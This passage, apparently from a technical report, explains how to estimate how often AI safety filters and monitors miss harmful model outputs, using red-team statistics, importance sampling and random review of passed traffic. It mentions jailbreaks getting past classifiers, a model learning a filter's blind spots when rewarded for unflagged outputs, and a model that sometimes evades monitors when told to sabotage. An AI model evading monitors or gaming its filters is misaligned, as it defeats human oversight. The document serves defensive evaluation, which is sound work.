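A similar calculation is possible with results from Sharma and colleagues, who sampled prompts from their red-teaming and ran them with different safeguards. Without classifiers, the safety-trained model gave harmful replies to about 14 percent of the prompts. A classifier on the input cut this to 2 percent, and adding one on the output cut it to 0.5 percent. Dividing these two rates by the rate without classifiers gives implied miss rates of about 14 percent for the input classifier alone and 3.6 percent for both.

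Most of these prompts weren't successful attacks, since even a model with no safety training gave harmful replies to only 16 percent. Counting every red-team prompt as a failure would have put the miss rate of the two classifiers at 0.5 percent, a seventh of the better estimate. An improved version of the classifiers did even better on the same prompts, but Sharma and colleagues caution that this result may not be representative because the red-teamers had never attacked that version.

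Anthropic summarizes its first-generation classifiers with different figures, a drop in jailbreak success from 86 to 4.4 percent. Dividing 4.4 by 86 gives a miss rate of about 5 percent, close to the 3.6 percent on the red-team sample, even though the failure rate without classifiers is six times as high. The two miss rates could have been further apart.

The 1.4 percent for the activation probe is harder to convert to a miss rate. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reply is harmful and the probe never flags the exchange. If the denominator is all 7,000 or so exchanges, 1.4 percent is P(H and not F) for this set, not the miss rate. The miss rate would then be 2.8 percent if half of the exchanges had harmful replies, and 10 percent if 14 percent did, as in the earlier sample. One strength of the set is that nobody had trained a classifier on any exchange by the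 same red-teamers.

Cunningham and colleagues report how often red-teamers found a "high-risk vulnerability" in the finished system, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. They define such a vulnerability as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions about weapons. Red-teamers found one in about 198,000 attempts, which took an estimated 1,736 hours. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older system. If the new system were no better, 198,000 attempts would be expected to turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12 percent. The new system is plausibly better, but this comparison alone doesn't establish that.

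A discovery rate like this helps estimate how much work an attacker faces. It can't serve as a miss rate, because one vulnerability, once found, can yield any number of harmful outputs.

Anthropic's production figure is a flag rate. The system flagged 0.05 percent of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 while running in shadow mode from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The paper defines this as the share of all queries that the system would refuse, but Anthropic's post calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. The two would be the same only if every flag were a false alarm. Neither rate measures misses, because a filter that flagged nothing would miss every harmful output and still score 0 percent.

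Large changes in the number of blocks are also hard to interpret. OpenAI says that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. Recall can't exceed 100 percent, so if traffic was unchanged, better detection alone could produce a tenfold increase only if the earlier safeguards caught at most a tenth of the harmful activity. Much of the increase probably comes from blocking a wider range of requests. OpenAI says that it started conservatively and that the measures can get in the way of harmless users. To learn about misses from traffic, someone has to examine conversations that the filter passed.

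### Training the model on what the filter catches

Training the guarded model further can raise the filter's miss rate, as in the earlier example with explicit and disguised requests. The effect can be much stronger if the developer uses the filter to find the failures that the training removes.

Suppose a certain amount of traffic produces 100 failures. Of these, 90 are type A, which the filter misses 5 percent of the time, and 10 are type B, which it misses 80 percent of the time. Training then removes every failure the filter catches.

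| | Type A | Type B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures before training | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Misses before training | 4.5 | 8 | 12.5 |
| Failures after training | 4.5 | 8 | 12.5 |
| Misses after training, on fresh outputs | 0.2 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

The miss rate rises from 12.5 percent to 53 percent because type B's share of the failures rises from a tenth to nearly two thirds. Users are better off, because the harmful outputs that reach them fall from 12.5 to 6.6. But an operator who multiplies the newly measured failure rate by the old miss rate would expect only 1.6.

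The 53 percent figure assumes that the filter misses outputs of each type partly by chance, so it catches some of the fresh ones. But a prompt filter usually gives the same result for the same prompt. If training removed every failure on the prompts that such a filter blocks, the model would fail only on prompts that the filter passes. The miss rate would then be 100 percent, and all 12.5 harmful outputs would still reach users. For an output filter, the miss rate could be anywhere between 53 and 100 percent, depending on how much the model's wording varies from one reply to the next.

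If training only removes failures, and doesn't change how the remaining ones are written, the number of misses can't go up, so cutting failures by some factor can raise the miss rate by at most that factor. In *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post about its next major model, OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If every request not refused counts as a failure, failures fell from 41 to 8.5 per 100 requests, a factor of 4.8. A filter that missed 10 percent of Sol's failures on these requests could then miss anything from 0 to 48 percent of Astra's.

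That limit no longer holds if the developer rewards the model directly for outputs that the filter doesn't flag. The model can earn the reward by no longer producing harmful outputs, or by producing ones that the filter misses. In the example, the filter catches 87.5 failures before training. If more than about 7 percent of those became harmful outputs that pass the filter, total harm would increase.

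OpenAI says it trains GPT-5.6's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Keeping the filter out of the model's training removes the most direct way for the model to learn the filter's blind spots, but the two can still share blind spots. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used a single taxonomy of biological threats to train the model and to build its filters, so a danger missing from the taxonomy could get past both. Running the filter on the model's own failures would show how much correlation is left.

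Astra also shows that a better-behaved model can be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. A monitor that misses more will raise fewer flags even if behaviour stays the same, so the number of flags alone can't show how much of the drop comes from better behaviour. Misses could explain the whole drop only if the monitor's recall had also halved, and OpenAI's other alignment tests suggest that much of the improvement is real.

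### When to measure again

A change to the guarded model calls for the most work, because the new model may no longer produce the old failures. Such changes are frequent. In August 2026, OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna with the same safeguards as in July. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists at least two updates to GPT-6 models in October 2026. An operator can reasonably reuse a filter after such a change, but should estimate its miss rate again using failures from the new model. A new system prompt or new tools can also change the failures, even if the underlying model is the same.

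If only the filter or its threshold changes, the stored failures remain valid because, by definition, they are counted before the filter acts. Running the new filter over them gives the new miss rate with little extra work, unless the developer has used those failures to improve the filter. After OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, for instance, the share of CyberGym tasks solved with one jailbreak fell from 10 percent to zero, which shows that the fix worked on that jailbreak. But the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expected further testing to find similar ones.

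Old attacks are still worth rerunning to check that patched vulnerabilities stay patched, but new attacks are needed too. For Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier testing and began a new wave of red-teaming. In its fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. Astra's high refusal rates on those tests are better evidence of how it handles new attacks than a perfect score on old ones would be.

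A change in users can take less work to handle. If the operator knows the miss rate for each type of failure, and the model and the filter are unchanged, the operator only needs to update the weight given to each type. In the example before training, a doubling of type B's share from 10 to 20 percent of failures would raise the miss rate from 12.5 to 20 percent. But reweighting works only for types already in the sample. A new product, a new language or a widely shared jailbreak can introduce types of failure that the operator has never scored.

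Some operators also need a separate miss rate for each group of users. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers and biologists more permissive settings, and applies stricter refusals and broader monitoring to accounts it considers high-risk. These groups differ in what they ask, how the model answers and what the filter blocks. An average over all users would mostly reflect ordinary users, who are the least likely to be seeking serious harm.

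## How can rare failures be sampled before deployment?

Before launch, an operator can collect a model's own failures by running it on prompts from the expected population and keeping every output that the reference judge labels harmful. The operator then runs the filter on these outputs. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, which is close to the harassment rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, collecting 100 failures takes about a million outputs, and the judge has to evaluate all of them. Even 100 failures give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If the filter misses 30 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 40 percent.

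The number of outputs needed to estimate a failure rate grows in inverse proportion to that rate. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) put the number at about 100 billion for a one-in-a-billion probability and a standard error of 10 percent.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Many safety tests take only one output per prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. First they took one answer per query by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Then they drew 10,000 random answers to each query.

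| Model | Queries answered harmfully, greedy decoding | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples affected which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond 1,000 samples per query the order reversed.

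Greedy decoding accounts for part of the gap. If a model refuses a query 999 times in 1,000, greedy decoding will almost always show the refusal, however often the tester repeats the query. Sampling one random output per prompt gives the right average failure rate over enough prompts, but 313 prompts are far too few when failures are rare.

The 74 percent is the share of queries that failed at least once, so it isn't a failure rate either. A query that fails once in 10,000 tries on average has a 63 percent chance of failing during this test, and if it does, it counts as much as a query that fails every third time. Karne's count of answered prompts has the same distortion. The percentages also depend heavily on the judge, since one that wrongly labeled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of safe queries.

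### The low-probability problem

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the general problem of estimating the probability of a model output that is too rare to turn up in a random sample, given a precisely defined distribution of inputs. They used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) as inputs. They estimated the probability that the model would choose one particular token next. To learn the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs, but they gave each estimation method only 65,536.

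Two approaches can be used to estimate the probability of a rare failure before deployment. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the failure, samples them more often than they would normally occur, and then corrects the estimate for this oversampling. Extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's activations or output scores on ordinary inputs, and uses the tail of that distribution to estimate the probability of the failure.

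Importance sampling was more accurate, but it depends on finding examples of the rare output. Wu and Hilton mention a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can work backwards from output to input. No feasible search would find an input that produces a given hash, yet the probability of that hash is easy to calculate. Searches also fail with ordinary models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that searching over inputs often gives an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which an operator could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

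Extrapolation estimates the probability of a harmful output without generating any harmful text, so it provides no examples for testing the filter.

### Sampling from a less safe version

Angell and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and apply importance sampling to the model's outputs. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Make an altered version of the guarded model that gives harmful answers more often. They did this by shifting the model's activations.
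2. Draw n outputs from the altered version and have the judge mark the harmful ones.
3. For each harmful output, divide the probability that the guarded model would write exactly this text by the probability that the altered version would. The result is the output's weight.
4. Add up the weights of the harmful outputs and divide by n.

With M for the guarded model, Q for the altered version and H equal to 1 for a harmful output, this is

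weight w = M(y given x) ÷ Q(y given x)

failure rate on prompt x ≈ (1 ÷ n) × Σ w · H

Suppose the guarded model writes a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered version writes it once in 10. Each occurrence in the altered version's outputs then gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001. About 50 of 500 outputs from the altered version will be this answer, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, which matches the guarded model's true rate. Five hundred outputs from the guarded model itself would most likely not include the answer.

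The estimate is right on average as long as the altered version has some chance of producing every harmful output that the guarded model could produce. Two adjustments help meet this condition and keep the weights from varying too much. One blends the guarded model's token probabilities into those of the altered version. The other uses the altered version to generate only the beginning of an answer and the guarded model to generate the rest. Tokens generated by the guarded model have the same probability in the weight's numerator and denominator, so they cancel. Angell and colleagues tuned the strength of the alteration and both adjustments on a tenth of the queries.

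The paper's estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and 500 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities near 0.0001. The comparison can't extend to much smaller probabilities, because the reference values come from 10,000 plain outputs per query. For a query with a failure probability of 0.001, a sample of that size would contain about 10 failures, giving a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.0005 to 0.0018. The paper also lists estimates as small as 5 in a trillion for single queries, but none of its experiments could confirm figures that small.

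### From the failure rate to the miss rate

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model fails and don't consider a filter. The same weights can give the filter's miss rate, though, by a short derivation. The own-failure miss rate is P(H and not F) divided by P(H). Importance sampling can estimate both probabilities from the same n outputs, and n cancels in the division:

own-failure miss rate ≈ Σ w · H · (1 − F) ÷ Σ w · H

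The estimated miss rate is the total weight of the harmful outputs that the filter misses, divided by the total weight of all harmful outputs. To cover a population of prompts, the operator draws prompts from it at random and takes the same number of outputs for each. The operator then computes both totals across all prompts before dividing, rather than averaging the miss rates of individual prompts.

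Suppose the altered version produces 200 harmful outputs. Most are blunt, and some are hedged with warnings and disclaimers.

| | Blunt | Hedged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Missed by the filter | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Weight of each output | 0.001 | 0.01 | |
| Total weight | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Weight of the missed outputs | 0.008 | 0.20 | 0.208 |

Counting outputs equally gives a miss rate of 28 ÷ 200, or 14 percent, while weighting them gives 0.208 ÷ 0.56, or 37 percent. The rates differ because the altered version, which no longer tends to refuse, mostly answers bluntly, in a style the filter recognizes. Blunt answers make up 80 percent of the sample but only 29 percent of what the guarded model would produce when it fails.

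A developer who tests a filter on the raw outputs of an unsafe variant would therefore report a miss rate of 14 percent when the relevant rate is 37 percent. The same concern applies to benchmarks that use models with their refusals removed, as Wu and colleagues did for half of the writers in TRACE. The test could also overstate the miss rate, if the unsafe variant wrote in a style that made harmful outputs harder for the filter to detect.

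Uneven weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²

The effective sample size for the 200 harmful outputs is 0.56² ÷ 0.00416, or about 75, so they estimate the miss rate about as precisely as 75 failures drawn from the guarded model would. This can still require far fewer outputs than plain sampling. If the 200 harmful outputs came from 1,000 outputs in total, the guarded model's failure rate is 0.56 ÷ 1,000, or 0.00056, and plain sampling would need about 134,000 outputs to find 75 failures.

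### Long outputs and unstable weights

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole output is the product of its token probabilities. The weight is therefore a product of ratios, one for each token, as Yang and colleagues point out. If the guarded model makes each token of a 500-token answer 2 percent more likely than the altered version does, the weight is 1.02 to the power of 500, or about 20,000. Small differences in style can thus give one output thousands of times the weight of another.

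A single output with a large weight can dominate the estimate. Adding one more harmful output with a weight of 1 to the table above would raise the estimated miss rate from 37 to 77 percent if the filter missed that output, or lower the rate to 13 percent if the filter caught it. Either way, the effective sample size would fall from 75 to about 2, so the operator could at least tell that the estimate was worthless.

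Yang and colleagues address this by training the altered version to produce the event more often while penalizing it for drifting from the original model. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and on a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. The main test estimated the probability that a particular token would appear in an output of up to 50 tokens. They chose this event because its true probability can be calculated accurately. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation used for training. The estimates were still loose. When each estimate used 128 outputs from GPT-2, 95 percent of the estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

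Fifty tokens is also very short. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and all of those tokens count toward the weight even if the judge reads only the answer. In a conversation with several turns, the weights of the turns multiply, and the evaluator needs a simulated user to write the user's messages. Angell and colleagues give formulas for both cases but tested only single replies from models that don't reason first.

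### An independent retest

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no altered version of the model. The guarded model writes many outputs in parallel and pauses at set points. The algorithm sorts the unfinished outputs into groups by how likely they seem to become harmful. It then copies outputs in the small groups that seem more likely to become harmful and discards some in the large groups that seem less likely to. Each group's total weight stays the same and is shared equally among its members, so the estimate is right on average even if the sorting is poor. These weights would fit into the miss-rate formula above without change.

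They compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 outputs per run and averaging five runs. The last column below gives the calculated typical error for five runs of plain sampling with the same number of outputs.

| Type of harm | Failure rate | Error, Angell and colleagues' method | Error, Liu and colleagues' method | Typical error, plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
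| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 14% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 16% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% | 28% |

At failure rates of 2 to 4 percent, plain sampling would probably have beaten both elaborate methods. Such methods become worthwhile only when failures are rarer than that, and even at 0.25 percent the better of the two only matches plain sampling.

The results for Angell and colleagues' method look much worse here than in their own paper, but the retest may not be a fair one. For the first two types of harm, the altered version gave harmful outputs less often than the guarded model did, which defeats the purpose of altering it. The effective sample sizes were about 6, 5 and 1. The retest does show that the method can fail badly when the altered version is poorly tuned, and that an operator should check how often that version produces failures.

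The new method's advantage is modest too. When a tiny model had about a 1 in 80,000 chance of writing a toxic story, the best version of the method was roughly twice as efficient as plain sampling. When Liu and colleagues sorted the unfinished stories by toxicity score alone, the method became less efficient than plain sampling, because a story's first few words rarely indicate whether it will become toxic. Sorting by the model's internal activations worked better.

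### Failures that never enter the sample

An effective sample size can reveal unstable weights, but not a kind of failure that the altered version hardly ever writes. Suppose the guarded model also fails in a third way, by putting a dangerous detail in an otherwise ordinary answer. These failures are as common as the hedged ones, so they should carry a total weight of 0.40. If none of them appears in the sample, the table still shows an effective sample size of 75 and a miss rate of 37 percent. The true miss rate would be 63 percent if the filter missed all of these failures and 22 percent if it caught them all.

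In theory the estimate is still right on average, because such a failure would very rarely appear with an enormous weight, but this doesn't help someone who has only one sample. Yang and colleagues stress that the observed weights can look normal while whole regions of failures are missing, and that training makes this worse when it pushes the altered version towards the failures that are easiest to find. One partial check is to run as large a plain sample as the budget allows. If even a few of its failures are of a kind absent from the weighted sample, the weighted estimate is incomplete.

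The same problem arises when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues collected samples for one threshold of toxicity, then lowered the threshold and reused the samples. Two methods that steer sampling towards outputs above the original threshold, including that of Angell and colleagues, underestimated the new probability by about 60 percent, because their samples contained few of the milder stories that now counted. Estimates from the best versions of the new method were within about 2 percent of the correct value. An operator who expects to revise the content policy or replace the judge has reason to prefer samples from the guarded model itself.

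### Working without access to the model

Importance sampling needs token probabilities from both the original model and an altered version, and making the altered version usually requires the model's weights. A developer has all of this, but a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't, so its only options are plain sampling and black-box methods.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for sampling rare failures. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme replies, generates variations on them, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold each time. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept in each round and the fraction of the last group that meets the target. If each of three rounds keeps the most extreme tenth, and 30 percent of the last group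 meets the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003. The method produced estimates for models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries.

The study by Eshra and colleagues measured extremely long and repetitive replies. Harmful replies may be harder to approach in steps, because length can increase gradually but a refusal often gives no sign of how close the model came to answering. The prompts are also artificial, assembled from random points in another model's vocabulary space. The researchers say their probabilities don't estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

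### The prompts still decide the answer

Every method so far gives a result for the prompts that the evaluator chose, and small changes to those prompts can change the result greatly. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28 percent with the worst of the 25 paraphrases. Plain sampling confirmed the general pattern. With 100 outputs per query, the same model gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of a subset of queries in their original wording and to 61 percent in their worst paraphrase.

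This has a direct consequence for prompt filters. Such a filter gives one verdict per prompt, so the miss-rate formula reduces to

own-failure miss rate ≈ Σ p(x) · (1 − F(x)) ÷ Σ p(x)

where p(x) is the estimated failure rate on prompt x and the sums run over prompts drawn from the population. If both wordings of the xenophobia question were equally common, the filter's verdict on the paraphrase would count about two million times as much as its verdict on the original. A test on the original wording would say next to nothing about the filter's real miss rate. The extra effort in such a case should go into collecting realistic wordings, because a more exact estimate for the original would barely change the sum.

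Real conversations are the obvious source of samples, and OpenAI used them to forecast harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared such forecasts with what happened after release for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

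When Williams and colleagues separated the sources of error, they found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved, rather than from the prompts. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An operator measuring a filter therefore has reason to collect failures with the same tools and system prompt that users will get.

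These simulations use plain sampling, so they also need many samples to find rare failures. The study analyzed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, and its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 3 in 100,000. Importance sampling on realistic prompts could in principle sample rarer failures. Angell and colleagues leave that to future work, partly because they needed prompts with failure rates high enough to check against plain sampling.

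### Forecasting from a smaller test

A test may also be too small to contain the worst prompts. If one prompt in a million reliably makes the model fail, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly not include one, but a service that receives a million prompts a day will get about one daily. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such cases from the prompts in a small test.

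They first estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. This is p(x) under another name. They then look at how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the value that only one prompt in n exceeds, the pattern is

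−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

with constants C and k that Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest values in the test. In practice this means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, by a factor of two thirds. The forecast for one prompt in 10,000 is then 10^−2.67, or 0.2 percent, and for one in 100,000 it is 10^−1.78, or 1.7 percent.

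The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

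Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, because drawing enough random outputs for every prompt would have taken too much computation. Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer instead. In a test, they used 30 percent of their paraphrases to accurately predict the highest risk among the other 70 percent. But they split the paraphrases randomly, so nearly every query had paraphrases in both groups, and the "unseen" prompts were new wordings of familiar requests. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and note that attackers may adapt.

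Forecasts of this kind can cover the filter if the behaviour being forecast is a harmful output that the filter passes. The elicitation probability is then p(x)q(x), and the result is a forecast of residual risk. A tenfold error in that forecast may be tolerable, since one harmful output a month could still be distinguished from a thousand, but it is too large for estimating the miss rate, which would be the ratio of two such forecasts. If the true miss rate is 30 percent, a tenfold error in either forecast could produce an estimate of 3 percent or an impossible 300 percent.

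## How can misses in live traffic be counted, and how precisely?

The easiest way for an operator to look for a deployed model's harmful outputs is to review what the filter flagged. That review shows how many flags were correct, but it finds none of the misses, because those are all among the outputs that passed.

Facebook had this problem with hate speech. Of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found 23.6 percent before any user reported it when the company began publishing figures, and over 97 percent by 2021. As Facebook (2021) pointed out, this share doesn't show what the company is missing. The calculation leaves out hate speech that neither the systems nor users found.

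### A correction from medicine

Medical statisticians call the problem verification bias. Doctors give the definitive test for a disease mostly to people who screen positive, so they know little about how many ill people the screening missed. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of 500 imaginary patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 patients, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, a miss rate of only 9 percent.

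Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It scales the results up to the full size of each group:

caught = number of positives × share ill among the verified positives

missed = number of negatives × share ill among the verified negatives

corrected miss rate = missed ÷ (caught + missed)

The scan caught about 100 × 50/75 = 67 cancers and missed about 400 × 5/40 = 50, so its corrected miss rate is 43 percent.

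The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are as likely to be ill as those who didn't. This fails if doctors chose the 40 for biopsy because of their symptoms. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns of bias whenever anything besides the test result influences who gets verified. An operator who reviewed only the passed outputs that users complained about would break the same assumption, whereas drawing passed outputs at random satisfies it.

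Researchers often overlook the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 54 percent of 112 studies in major medical journals had it.

### Reading a sample of what passed

Lawyers check for misses in a similar way. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over the relevant documents in its files, which it usually finds with search terms or software. In an elusion test, lawyers look for relevant documents that the search missed by reviewing a random sample of the "null set". The law firm Sidley describes this set as the documents that matched no search term, plus those that the searching party had judged irrelevant. In a patent dispute over neck-worn fans, documented by FindLaw, the null set held 590,706 documents. A sample of 2,397 contained two relevant ones, which suggests about 490 in the whole set.

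Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of a million outputs, and a review finds that 600 of the 1,000 are harmful. The operator then draws 5,000 of the 999,000 passed outputs at random and finds that one is harmful. Each sampled output represents about 200 passed outputs, so the estimate is about 200 misses. Adding the 600 catches gives about 800 failures, and the own-failure miss rate is 200 ÷ 800, or about 25 percent. Without the scaling, the operator would have counted 1 miss in 601 failures, or about 0.2 percent.

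The 25 percent estimate is very imprecise, though. An exact 95 percent binomial interval runs from 5 to 1,113 misses, so the miss rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 65 percent. The upper limit corresponds to a rate of 0.11 percent, at which a sample of 5,000 would contain one harmful output or none only 2.5 percent of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which the sample would contain at least one only 2.5 percent of the time. The more familiar interval, two standard errors either side of the estimate, works badly with such small counts. It would put the lower limit below zero and the upper limit at about half the exact one.

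A single output can greatly change the estimated miss rate. The estimate would have been 0 percent if the sample had contained no harmful output, and 40 percent if it had contained two. Cronin and Vickers describe a cervical cancer screening study of 435 women that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent because no missed case turned up among the women whom doctors examined further. One missed case would have lowered it to 70 percent.

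Elusion tests in law can give much tighter results. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example in which 3 of 1,078 sampled documents are relevant and the interval for recall runs from 83 to 99 percent. Each sampled document stands for about 93 documents, which is few compared with the 4,000 relevant ones the search had found. In the filter example, each sampled output stands for 200 outputs, equal to a third of the number the filter caught.

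The share of passed outputs that are harmful can be low even when the miss rate is high. In the filter example, this share is 0.02 percent, but it would be only 0.08 percent with no filter at all. Accuracy can mislead in the same way. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a keyword filter for toxic comments that classified nearly 95 percent of comments correctly but caught only 33 percent of the toxic ones.

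The flagged outputs need checking too. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents classified as relevant. If the operator in the example had assumed that all 1,000 flags were correct, they would have calculated a miss rate of 200 ÷ 1,200, or 17 percent.

A plain random sample must be very large to give a precise estimate. Estimating the rate of misses to within 20 percent of its value takes about 96 harmful outputs, because the relative standard error of a count is roughly one over its square root. If one passed output in 5,000 is harmful, finding that many means reading 480,000 passed outputs. Human reviewers could hardly read that many, but a language model could. OpenAI bases its estimates of how often its models misbehave in production on roughly 200,000 or more conversations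 per model. In the example, a sample of that size would contain about 40 harmful outputs and narrow the interval to between 19 and 31 percent, if the labels were right.

### Reading more of the suspicious outputs

An operator can get more from the same amount of reading by favouring outputs that a detector scores as risky. Each harmful output then needs a weight, much like the importance weights used before deployment:

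estimated misses = sum of 1 ÷ (chance of entering the sample), over the harmful outputs in the sample

Suppose a second detector scores all 999,000 passed outputs, and 150 of the 200 misses are among the 1,000 highest-scoring outputs. The operator reads all 1,000, each with a weight of 1, and a random sample of the rest. The table compares this design with plain random sampling, using the number of harmful outputs each sample would typically contain.

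| Passed outputs read | Harmful outputs found | Estimated misses | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 at random | 1 | 200 | 25% | 1–65% |
| Top 1,000, plus 4,000 of the rest | 150 + 0 | 150 | 20% | 20–64% |
| 21,000 at random | 4 | 190 | 24% | 8–45% |
| Top 1,000, plus 20,000 of the rest | 150 + 1 | 200 | 25% | 20–42% |

With 5,000 outputs, using the scores lets the operator find 150 misses and raises the lower end of the interval for the miss rate from 1 percent to 20 percent, but it hardly moves the upper end. To show that the rate is no more than half, the operator has to read many of the outputs that look safe, however good the detector is.

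Those outputs need to be sampled too, even though nearly all of them are harmless. An operator who read only the top 1,000 would report a miss rate of exactly 20 percent and would not find the other 50 misses. The usual error formula for this kind of sampling can lead to the same mistake, because it treats a group as free of harmful outputs if none turned up in the sample. In the second row, it would give an interval from 20 to 20 percent. Blind spots shared by several filters would also put misses in the apparently safe group, and the experiments by Karne and by Mishra and colleagues suggest that filters share many of them.

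The operator can use the filter's own score instead of a second detector's. This helps find harmful outputs that scored just below the threshold, but not those the filter gave very low scores.

Pinterest samples in this way every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that favours items with many views and high risk scores. It adds a small constant to every score, so even an item scored at zero can enter the sample. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as samples drawn by views alone. The gain in precision is smaller than that, because uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. A poor detector makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Pinterest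 replaces the scoring model, it checks that the old and new scores lead to compatible estimates.

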